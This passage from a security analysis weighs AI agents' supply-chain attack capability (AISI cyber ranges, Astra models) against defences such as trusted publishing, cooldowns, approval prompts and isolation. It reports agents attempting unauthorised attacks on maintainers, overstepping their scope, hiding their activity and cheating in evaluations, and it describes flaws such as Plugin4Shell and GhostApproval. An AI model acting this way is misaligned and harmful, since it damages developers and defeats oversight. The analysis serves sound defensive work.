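AISI has since tested this behaviour in simulations and found that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, attempts unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* identifies maintainers as the targets. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that Astra is better than its predecessor at staying within its authorised scope. Both can be true, because a model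 can behave better on average and still behave worse in one kind of situation. Neither result shows how often a real maintainer would give in.

### Simulated company networks

AISI measures agents' ability with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent has to complete a long attack. The first, called The Last Ones, has 32 steps. An expert would need about 20 hours to finish it, according to The Decoder, although *Frontier AI Cyber Capabilities* gives about 14 hours. The same source reports that in AISI's March 2026 results, the best model completed about 16 steps on average, at around £65 per attempt.

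Results improved quickly after that. The table combines figures from AISI, The Decoder, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

| Range | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
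| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | Every completed run |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

A small gain in reliability at each step greatly raises an agent's chance of completing a long attack. If all 32 steps of The Last Ones were equally hard and independent, an agent that succeeded at each step 96.3% of the time would finish the range in three attempts out of ten. At 98.4%, it would finish in six. A model can therefore seem unable to complete a long attack and then, after a modest improvement, complete one most of the time.

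The first two ranges are small, undefended networks, and the agent starts with access to them. They mostly test whether an agent can connect many known techniques without losing track of the task. Zero Energy is a better test of adaptation because it has stronger security controls and its designers did not plant a route for the agent to find. The two Astra models found routes, which is the best evidence so far that agents can adapt known methods to a fairly well-protected network.

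Twelve successes in 12 attempts leave some uncertainty, because a model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed every time in about one such run in twenty. Thesis9 also notes that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

The quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. In March, attempts on a much easier network cost more than that and usually stopped halfway through. Twenty hours of an expert's work on that easier network would cost $1,000 at $50 an hour. The average run may cost more than the quickest one, but even several times $50 would be cheap for access to a company's whole network.

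For attacks on developers, these results mainly affect how much an attacker can gain from each machine. A poisoned package can provide the initial access that the earlier ranges gave the agent. An ordinary script would only steal the credentials on the infected laptop, but an agent might use them to take over the employer's network. It could do this to many victims at once, whereas the attacker in Mexico had to direct each break-in personally.

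AISI has found models cheating in all of its cybersecurity evaluations, which could make such results look better than they are. Success rates alone don't distinguish shortcuts that depend on a quirk of the test, which would be useless to a criminal, from shortcuts that would also work as attacks on a real network.

AISI also disabled the Astra models' safeguards, so its results do not show what a member of the public could do with the models. But OpenAI agrees that the ability is real. Astra is its first model to reach the level of cyber capability it calls Critical. OpenAI says this means that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

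A company's safeguards on its own service don't help once people can download similar models. AISI estimates that the best downloadable models perform about as well on cybersecurity as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, a downloadable model would match GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025, so it has narrowed, but it could widen again.

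### When someone fights back

We can learn little from the ranges and the worm experiment about attacks on networks with active defenders. Zero Energy had stronger controls but no security team watching, and the worm's targets ran no defensive software. When no one is watching, an agent can set off many alarms and still count as successful. We don't know how many of the 12 successful runs a competent security team would have stopped.

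The accidents on the real internet did involve some defenders, with mixed results. Two of the organisations that Claude broke into did not notice until Anthropic told them. AISI's security staff noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after its agents began overstepping, and stopped every run within an hour. PyPI removed the malicious package in about an hour, but 15 systems had already run it.

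The agent that approached the open-source maintainer came closest to dealing with a person's resistance. When someone publicly challenged its code, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity, but the attack still failed.

We can't tell from one failure how often such attempts would fail, and an agent can make many of them cheaply. If one in a hundred succeeded, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of getting into at least one project. The true success rate could easily be ten times higher or lower, and real attempts wouldn't be independent if maintainers warned each other.

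## Whether defences cancel the advantage

The defences against package attacks with the best evidence behind them are fairly ordinary, such as removing malware quickly and waiting a few days before a machine accepts a new release. They don't depend on AI, and they work whether or not anyone is using an agent. But they protect only the projects and developers who adopt them, and some of the newer safeguards have had serious flaws. AI has helped defenders find flaws in programs such as Firefox, but there is little evidence yet that it gets malicious packages removed sooner.

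### Rules about who can publish

The right to publish a popular package is often the hardest thing for an attacker to get, so rules that protect it raise F, the fixed cost of a campaign. PyPI has required two-factor authentication on every account since January 2024, and GitHub began requiring it in 2023 for people who contribute code. npm has withdrawn its oldest type of publishing token, but some newer tokens can still be used to publish without a second factor until about January 2027.

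According to Datadog Security Labs, GitHub advises npm maintainers to go further than the rules and require a second factor for every release, using a security key or fingerprint instead of a typed code. A phishing email can trick a maintainer into typing a code into a fake page, but a security key works only with the genuine site.

GitHub also recommends trusted publishing, which eliminates stored tokens. The registry is set to accept releases from a particular build pipeline, and for each release the pipeline gets a new credential that expires within minutes. Malware on the maintainer's laptop then has no long-lived publishing token to steal, so the attacker also gains less from that machine.

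Both npm and PyPI offer trusted publishing, but npm doesn't require it. npm's early version worked with only a few build services and couldn't publish the first release of a new package, according to an article shared by feross in *NPM to implement staged publishing after turbulent shift off classic tokens*. A designer of PyPI's version objected that this was not true of trusted publishing in general, since PyPI's was meant to work with many services.

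Short-lived credentials don't help when an attacker can control the pipeline. This happened at TanStack in May 2026 and again at Red Hat on 1 June, when an attacker used a compromised employee account to make the pipeline publish more than 30 packages containing the Miasma worm. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* points out that these packages passed every check. They had valid certificates of origin, npm's trusted publishing accepted them, and the attacker never touched the protected main copy of the code. The checks established which pipeline had built the packages, but not whether the person who started the build had any right to.

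Attackers can also target maintainers directly. Adventures in Nodeland, a blog by a maintainer of Node.js (the program that runs JavaScript outside a browser), describes how people who sounded professional tried to get the maintainer to install what they claimed was review software. The same campaign targeted Aboukhadijeh and the maintainers of several other very popular packages. The blog argues that trusted publishing does not stop such deception. Someone who controls a maintainer's computer may be able to change the project and wait for the pipeline to publish it.

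### A flaw in trusted publishing

Trusted publishing had a weakness of its own. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) reports Bloom Security's finding that npm recognised a trusted project by its GitHub repository's name, not by a permanent ID. In some circumstances, an outsider could have published malicious versions of a package without stealing any credential. The flaw exposed more than 1,500 packages. GitHub released a fix on 2 October 2026, almost four months after Bloom reported the problem.

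Most of these packages had few users. Together they had just over 10 million lifetime downloads, an average of about 6,700 each, while the most popular TanStack package gets 12.7 million a week. But the flaw would have brought F close to zero for an attacker who found it first. Carlini and colleagues argue that unpopular software becomes worth attacking when attacks are cheap to prepare, and an agent that could check thousands of small packages for such a weakness would fit that argument well.

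### How quickly malware disappears

Scanning and removal reduce n, the number of machines an attacker can reach. Published removal times vary enormously.

| Malicious release | How long it stayed available | Would a three-day wait have avoided it? |
|---|---|---|
| Package that Claude Mythos 5 published on PyPI during a test | About 1 hour | Yes |
| Mistral's npm packages, May 2026 | 3 hours 8 minutes | Yes |
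| Nx packages, August 2025 | Just over 4 hours | Yes |
| False Claude Code extension, October 2026 | About 11 hours | Yes, if the marketplace had allowed one |
| PhantomRaven packages on npm, 2025 | Up to two or three months | No |
| Popular malicious skill that Zenity reported | Months | No |

The security company Koi gave the name PhantomRaven to a campaign of 126 credential-stealing packages. The campaign began in August 2025, and about 80 of the packages were still on npm when Koi reported it on 29 October, according to technology24foryou's *NPM flooded with malicious packages downloaded more than 86,000 times* (2025). The packages fetched unvetted code from outside npm during installation, so a scanner that examined only npm's copy would find little.

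The 126 packages averaged about 680 downloads each. Many more people and scanners examine popular packages, which probably explains most of the difference in removal times. If so, an attacker has to choose between reaching many people for a few hours and reaching far fewer for months. Agents make the second option more attractive if they can produce and maintain many obscure packages cheaply.

### Waiting before accepting a new release

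When malware usually disappears within hours, developers can avoid most of it by refusing any release less than a few days old, a delay they call a cooldown.

In an example with invented figures, an attacker spends $10,000 to poison a release of a popular package. The release compromises 1,000 machines an hour until the registry removes it after four hours, for a total of 4,000 machines at $2.50 each. If three-quarters of those machines had been set to wait three days before installing new releases, the attacker would have compromised only 1,000, at $10 each.

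If every machine waits three days before installing a new release, the outcome depends on how people discover the malware. If scanners or researchers find it within four hours by examining the release, the attacker reaches nobody. But if discovery depends on a victim noticing something wrong, the wait only postpones the attack, because the registry still takes four hours to remove the release once machines start installing it, and the attacker still gets 4,000 machines. The real outcome is probably somewhere in between. If scanners catch nine in ten such releases during the wait and victims have to discover the tenth, the attacker gets an average of 400 machines per campaign, at $25 each.

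A similar problem arises if only some machines wait and nobody notices the malware until it has infected 4,000 machines. If three-quarters of machines wait, the rest install the release at 250 an hour, so the malware takes 16 hours to reach 4,000. The machines that wait are safe, but four times as many of the others get infected as in the first version of the example.

Defenders often detect attacks without relying on reports from victims. An outside researcher spotted the TanStack attack within 20 minutes, and Socket automatically examines every new open-source package. Having everyone wait before installing new releases would therefore probably protect many more people than it harmed, though it wouldn't stop malware that goes unnoticed for months.

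Waiting works even better against worms, because a maintainer who avoids the infected release can't pass it on. Suppose each infected maintainer would normally infect two others. If three-quarters of maintainers wait, and the registry removes each infected release before they install it, each infected maintainer would infect an average of only 0.5 others. An outbreak that began with ten maintainers would then stop at about 20 in total, whereas without waiting it would keep doubling.

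Waiting to install new releases also delays security fixes. *YUL* notes that cooldowns keep projects on outdated versions for days longer. This delay matters more now that attackers' agents can use a new update to develop an attack on anyone who hasn't installed it. Developers can exempt security fixes from the wait, but then someone other than the publisher should confirm that a release is a security fix.

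Developers also can't rely on an agent to wait before installing a new release unless told to. In *YUL*'s tests without its protective tool, agents chose the newest release, or allowed it, in all 61 valid runs on npm and PyPI. A person who uses the ordinary installation command also gets the newest release, so the agents didn't take an unusual risk, but they may install more packages. Adebayo reports Bloom's estimate that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer and close to 350 on some developers' machines.

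The larger figure is hard to reconcile with Bloom's other estimate, of two to three direct installations a day on developers' machines, or at most about 90 a month. The larger figure may describe only the busiest machines. Neither figure shows whether agents have increased the total without a comparable count of installations by people, but nobody is likely to examine 70 packages a month by hand.

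### Install scripts and fixed checks

npm's decision in July 2026 to block dependencies' install scripts by default lowers p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, because some malware no longer starts during installation. It is too early to say by how much. The ChainDrop worm infected more than 400 npm packages a few weeks after the change, so the new default certainly hasn't ended such attacks. Many developers had presumably not upgraded by then, and some malware starts in other ways.

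Fixed checks can also stop a bad package before any of its code runs, as Bagmar and Saraf's small program did in most of their scenarios. Tencent (2026) offers such a check, Atuin, for its own coding agent. Tencent worries that attackers could learn which packages a particular model tends to choose and poison those. A rule outside the model helps against this because an attacker can't get round it just by finding text that changes the model's output.

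The rule still has to cover every route to the same result. Vyskočil and colleagues argue that lists of forbidden commands fail in practice because agents find another way to do the same thing, often without bad intent. A check in the installing program is harder to avoid by accident than one that looks for particular commands. Even *YUL*, which blocks and rechecks each attempt to declare an outdated package, occasionally left agents with an old version. None of these tests included an attacker trying to defeat the check.

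### The dispute over Claude Code's trust prompt

Approval prompts give a person one more chance to stop an attack, but a person can judge only what the prompt shows. In May 2026, the security company Adversa AI argued that one of Claude Code's prompts showed too little. When a developer opens an unfamiliar project, Claude Code asks whether it is "a project you created or one you trust", and the default answer is yes. SecurityWeek's *AI Coding Agents Could Fuel Next Supply Chain Crisis* reports Adversa's finding that a single keypress could let a malicious project start programs with all the developer's permissions, without any action by the model.

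Anthropic declined to treat this as a flaw, arguing that someone who says they trust a folder has consented to the use of everything in it. Adversa replied that consent means little when users don't know what the folder contains, and proposed that projects should not be able to approve their own tools. It also found that the command-line versions of Gemini, Cursor and Copilot behaved the same way as Claude Code.

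Anthropic's argument is reasonable for a folder the developer wrote, but much weaker for one they have just downloaded. SafeDep has observed that developers accept such prompts without reading them, and Anthropic itself reports that users approve nearly all the permission prompts they see. Whoever is responsible in principle, a prompt that nearly everyone accepts does little to lower the attacker's chance of success.

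The disagreement appears to be unresolved. Wiz later reported a related problem called GhostApproval in six coding tools, where the approval prompt could name a harmless file while the agent changed a different one. Windsurf made the change before the prompt even appeared. Amazon, Cursor and Google fixed their products, according to ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools left developers*. Anthropic again said that the user had consented, but it added a warning at around the same time, and current versions of Claude Code identify the file a change will actually affect. There is no evidence that anyone used GhostApproval in an attack.

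OpenAI's Codex has moved closer to what Adversa wanted. Since August 2026, it has asked developers whether they trust an unfamiliar project before loading any of its settings, and the default answer is no. If the developer declines, Codex ignores all of them (*Codex CLI v0.147.0*, 2026). A developer who says yes without thinking is still exposed.

Other vendors want to ask people for approval less often. In June 2026, Cursor added an automated review mode to its command-line agent, as a compromise between running only approved commands and running everything. Vyskočil and colleagues doubt that one model can reliably supervise another, since an attacker who can trick one agent might be able to trick two. The value of a second model depends on how often it misses the same attacks as the first. If each independently misses 20% of attacks, only 4% will get past both, but if they always miss the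 same attacks, the second model won't catch any more.

The security company Sophos recommends using fixed controls wherever possible and treating the model's own caution as an extra layer. This seems right, given how much Bagmar and Saraf's results varied when they ran the same model in a different harness.

### Keeping credentials away from agents

Developers can also limit what an agent can reach, on the assumption that it will sometimes be fooled. Vyskočil and colleagues built Terok, which runs the agent in a container (an isolated environment on the same computer) and keeps the developer's personal files and unrelated projects outside. They want agents to work for long periods without supervision, so they treat the model, everything it reads and all the code it writes as untrusted.

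The agent's own credential is the hardest secret to protect. The agent needs it to use its AI service, but a malicious package running alongside the agent can probably read anything the agent can. Vyskočil and colleagues therefore argue that such credentials must be kept outside the container. A separate program can supply them when the agent contacts the service.

Isolation mainly reduces what an attacker can steal from each machine. A poisoned package in a well-designed container could still damage the project but would have no publishing token or cloud password to steal. This protection covers only packages installed inside the container, and it works only if malware can't escape, which is an assumption of Terok's design. Isolation also takes more effort than accepting an agent's default settings, and Codex's defaults leave most of the machine's files readable.

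### Pinned extensions and Plugin4Shell

Like packages, extensions for agents can be harmless at first and turn malicious in a later version. According to Red Hat (2026), extensions for Claude Code inherit all the user's permissions, and reinstalling one may install whatever version its publisher currently offers. A marketplace can prevent this by pinning an extension, which means listing one exact version that somebody has reviewed. The agent should then install only that version.

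On 17 September 2026, the company Air Security disclosed a flaw, Plugin4Shell, that made this promise unreliable in Claude Code, Codex, Copilot and Gemini CLI. Constantin (2026) explains in *Plugin4Shell* that all four agents asked for the pinned version but didn't check that they had received it. Someone who controlled an extension's source could substitute other code without the victim clicking on anything, and the installation would still appear correct.

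The attacker still had to control the extension first, by writing it or taking over a maintainer's account. Plugin4Shell didn't remove that step, the hardest part of the attack, but it did remove the protection that pinning should have given the extension's existing users. AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, the researchers' own account, emphasises that marketplaces could not fix the problem, so users had to update the agent itself.

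Anthropic fixed Claude Code in version 2.1.179, in June. OpenAI fixed Codex in version 0.146.0, and the researchers had confirmed that fix by 12 August. The latest information on the other two tools is from 27 September. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) found no reported fix for Copilot as of that date, and Google has said it won't patch Gemini CLI because it is retiring the product for most users.

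Registries often remove malware within hours, but flaws in the safeguards have taken much longer to fix. OpenAI released its fix roughly two months after Air Security told the vendors about the flaw, even though the repair takes about one line of code. Anthropic's release notes didn't mention its fix, so developers who read them to decide whether to update had no reason to hurry.

Extensions are also becoming more portable. On 6 August 2026, five companies including OpenAI and Microsoft published a shared format that lets one extension work in many agents, and Google joined the project the same day, according to GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* (2026). *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* (2026) notes that this was one day after Yang and colleagues showed how readily two agents ran harmful commands hidden in skills. A shared format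 gives companies one type of extension to check, but it also lets an attacker reach users of several agents with one malicious extension.

### What AI companies can stop

AI companies can refuse harmful requests, ban accounts and warn one another about attackers. For attackers who depend on commercial models, these measures raise both F and the cost of each additional target, v. Refusals blocked some of the requests in the Nx attack, and Anthropic banned the accounts connected with the Mexican break-ins. But a banned attacker can often get another account. ITPro reports that criminals resell discounted access to AI services on underground forums, and others steal it.

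Stolen accounts are particularly hard to recognise. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026), recent misuse has included the theft of business customers' credentials, which is difficult to detect without monitoring for abnormal activity. But some customers don't want Anthropic to keep their data, for good privacy reasons. Anthropic proposes storing the data in cloud systems that the customer controls and using it to look for misuse. It planned to introduce this in stages from autumn 2026, and to let eligible customers use two of its recent models with no data retention in the meantime.

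Threat reports help most when they contain technical traces that other companies can search for. Anthropic's report on the GTG-1002 espionage campaign contained none, which made it less useful to other defenders and weaker as evidence.

None of these measures works on a model running on the attacker's own hardware. Once someone has downloaded a model, its maker can't see the prompts or close the account, and the user may be able to remove the model's safeguards. The worm in Guan and colleagues' experiment ran on a downloadable model. Vyskočil and colleagues consider such models a good alternative for many programming tasks, although many of the leading models can't be downloaded. If AISI is right that downloadable models are four to seven months behind in cybersecurity, a company's safeguards delay criminals' access to a new ability by about that long, which helps if defenders use the time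 to fix security problems.

The restrictions also affect defenders. Anthropic has a programme for customers who want to use its models to test security by attacking systems, but only organisations can get this access. Jalloh (2026), in *Why AI Will Audit Your Website But Not Attack It*, points out that an individual can ask Claude to audit their own code but can't have it attack their own site to prove that a weakness is real. Freely available attack tools have no such restriction. The rule is understandable, since anyone can claim to own a website, but individuals maintain many widely used packages.

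### Whether AI helps defenders more

Mozilla's 271 fixes are strong evidence that AI can help the owners of a large program. Evidence of a similar benefit against malicious packages would have to show that defenders find them sooner with AI than without it. Google's example of a model recognising npm malware that ordinary scanners had missed is a single case. Socket has for years used language models to examine packages, but there seems to be no published comparison of how quickly malicious packages were removed before and after such scanning began.

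Faster scanning also doesn't guarantee faster removal, because somebody may have to check the alarms. Suppose a scanner examines 100,000 new releases, of which 100 are malicious. If it catches all 100 but also flags 0.5% of the harmless ones, it produces about 600 alarms, and five in six are false. A registry that removed every flagged release would anger many innocent maintainers. A second model could sort the alarms, but it would help only if it made different mistakes from the scanner.

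Models that inspect hostile code can become targets. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* reports research on agents that look for flaws and decide for themselves what is safe to run. The researchers argue that an attacker would exploit the same access these agents need for defensive work. They think other companies' coding agents probably have the same problem, and they raise it as a concern about programmes such as Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak. Defenders can reduce the danger by isolating the agent, as they would any program that handles malware.

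More automated coding may also leave people with more to review. Vyskočil and colleagues cite a study of over 33,000 code changes proposed by agents, which found that proper review took more human effort, especially for security. A defender who uses AI to inspect packages may therefore save time on that task but spend more time reviewing agents' code.

How much the available safeguards help will depend on how many people use them, and there are few figures on that either. Many Claude Code sessions begin with approval prompts switched off. Most of the repositories that SafeDep listed as infected by Miasma were still infected six days later, although their owners could have cleaned them with existing technology. There seem to be no comparable figures for waiting periods or isolated agents. npm's limit on install scripts may reach more developers than either, because they get it automatically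 when they upgrade.
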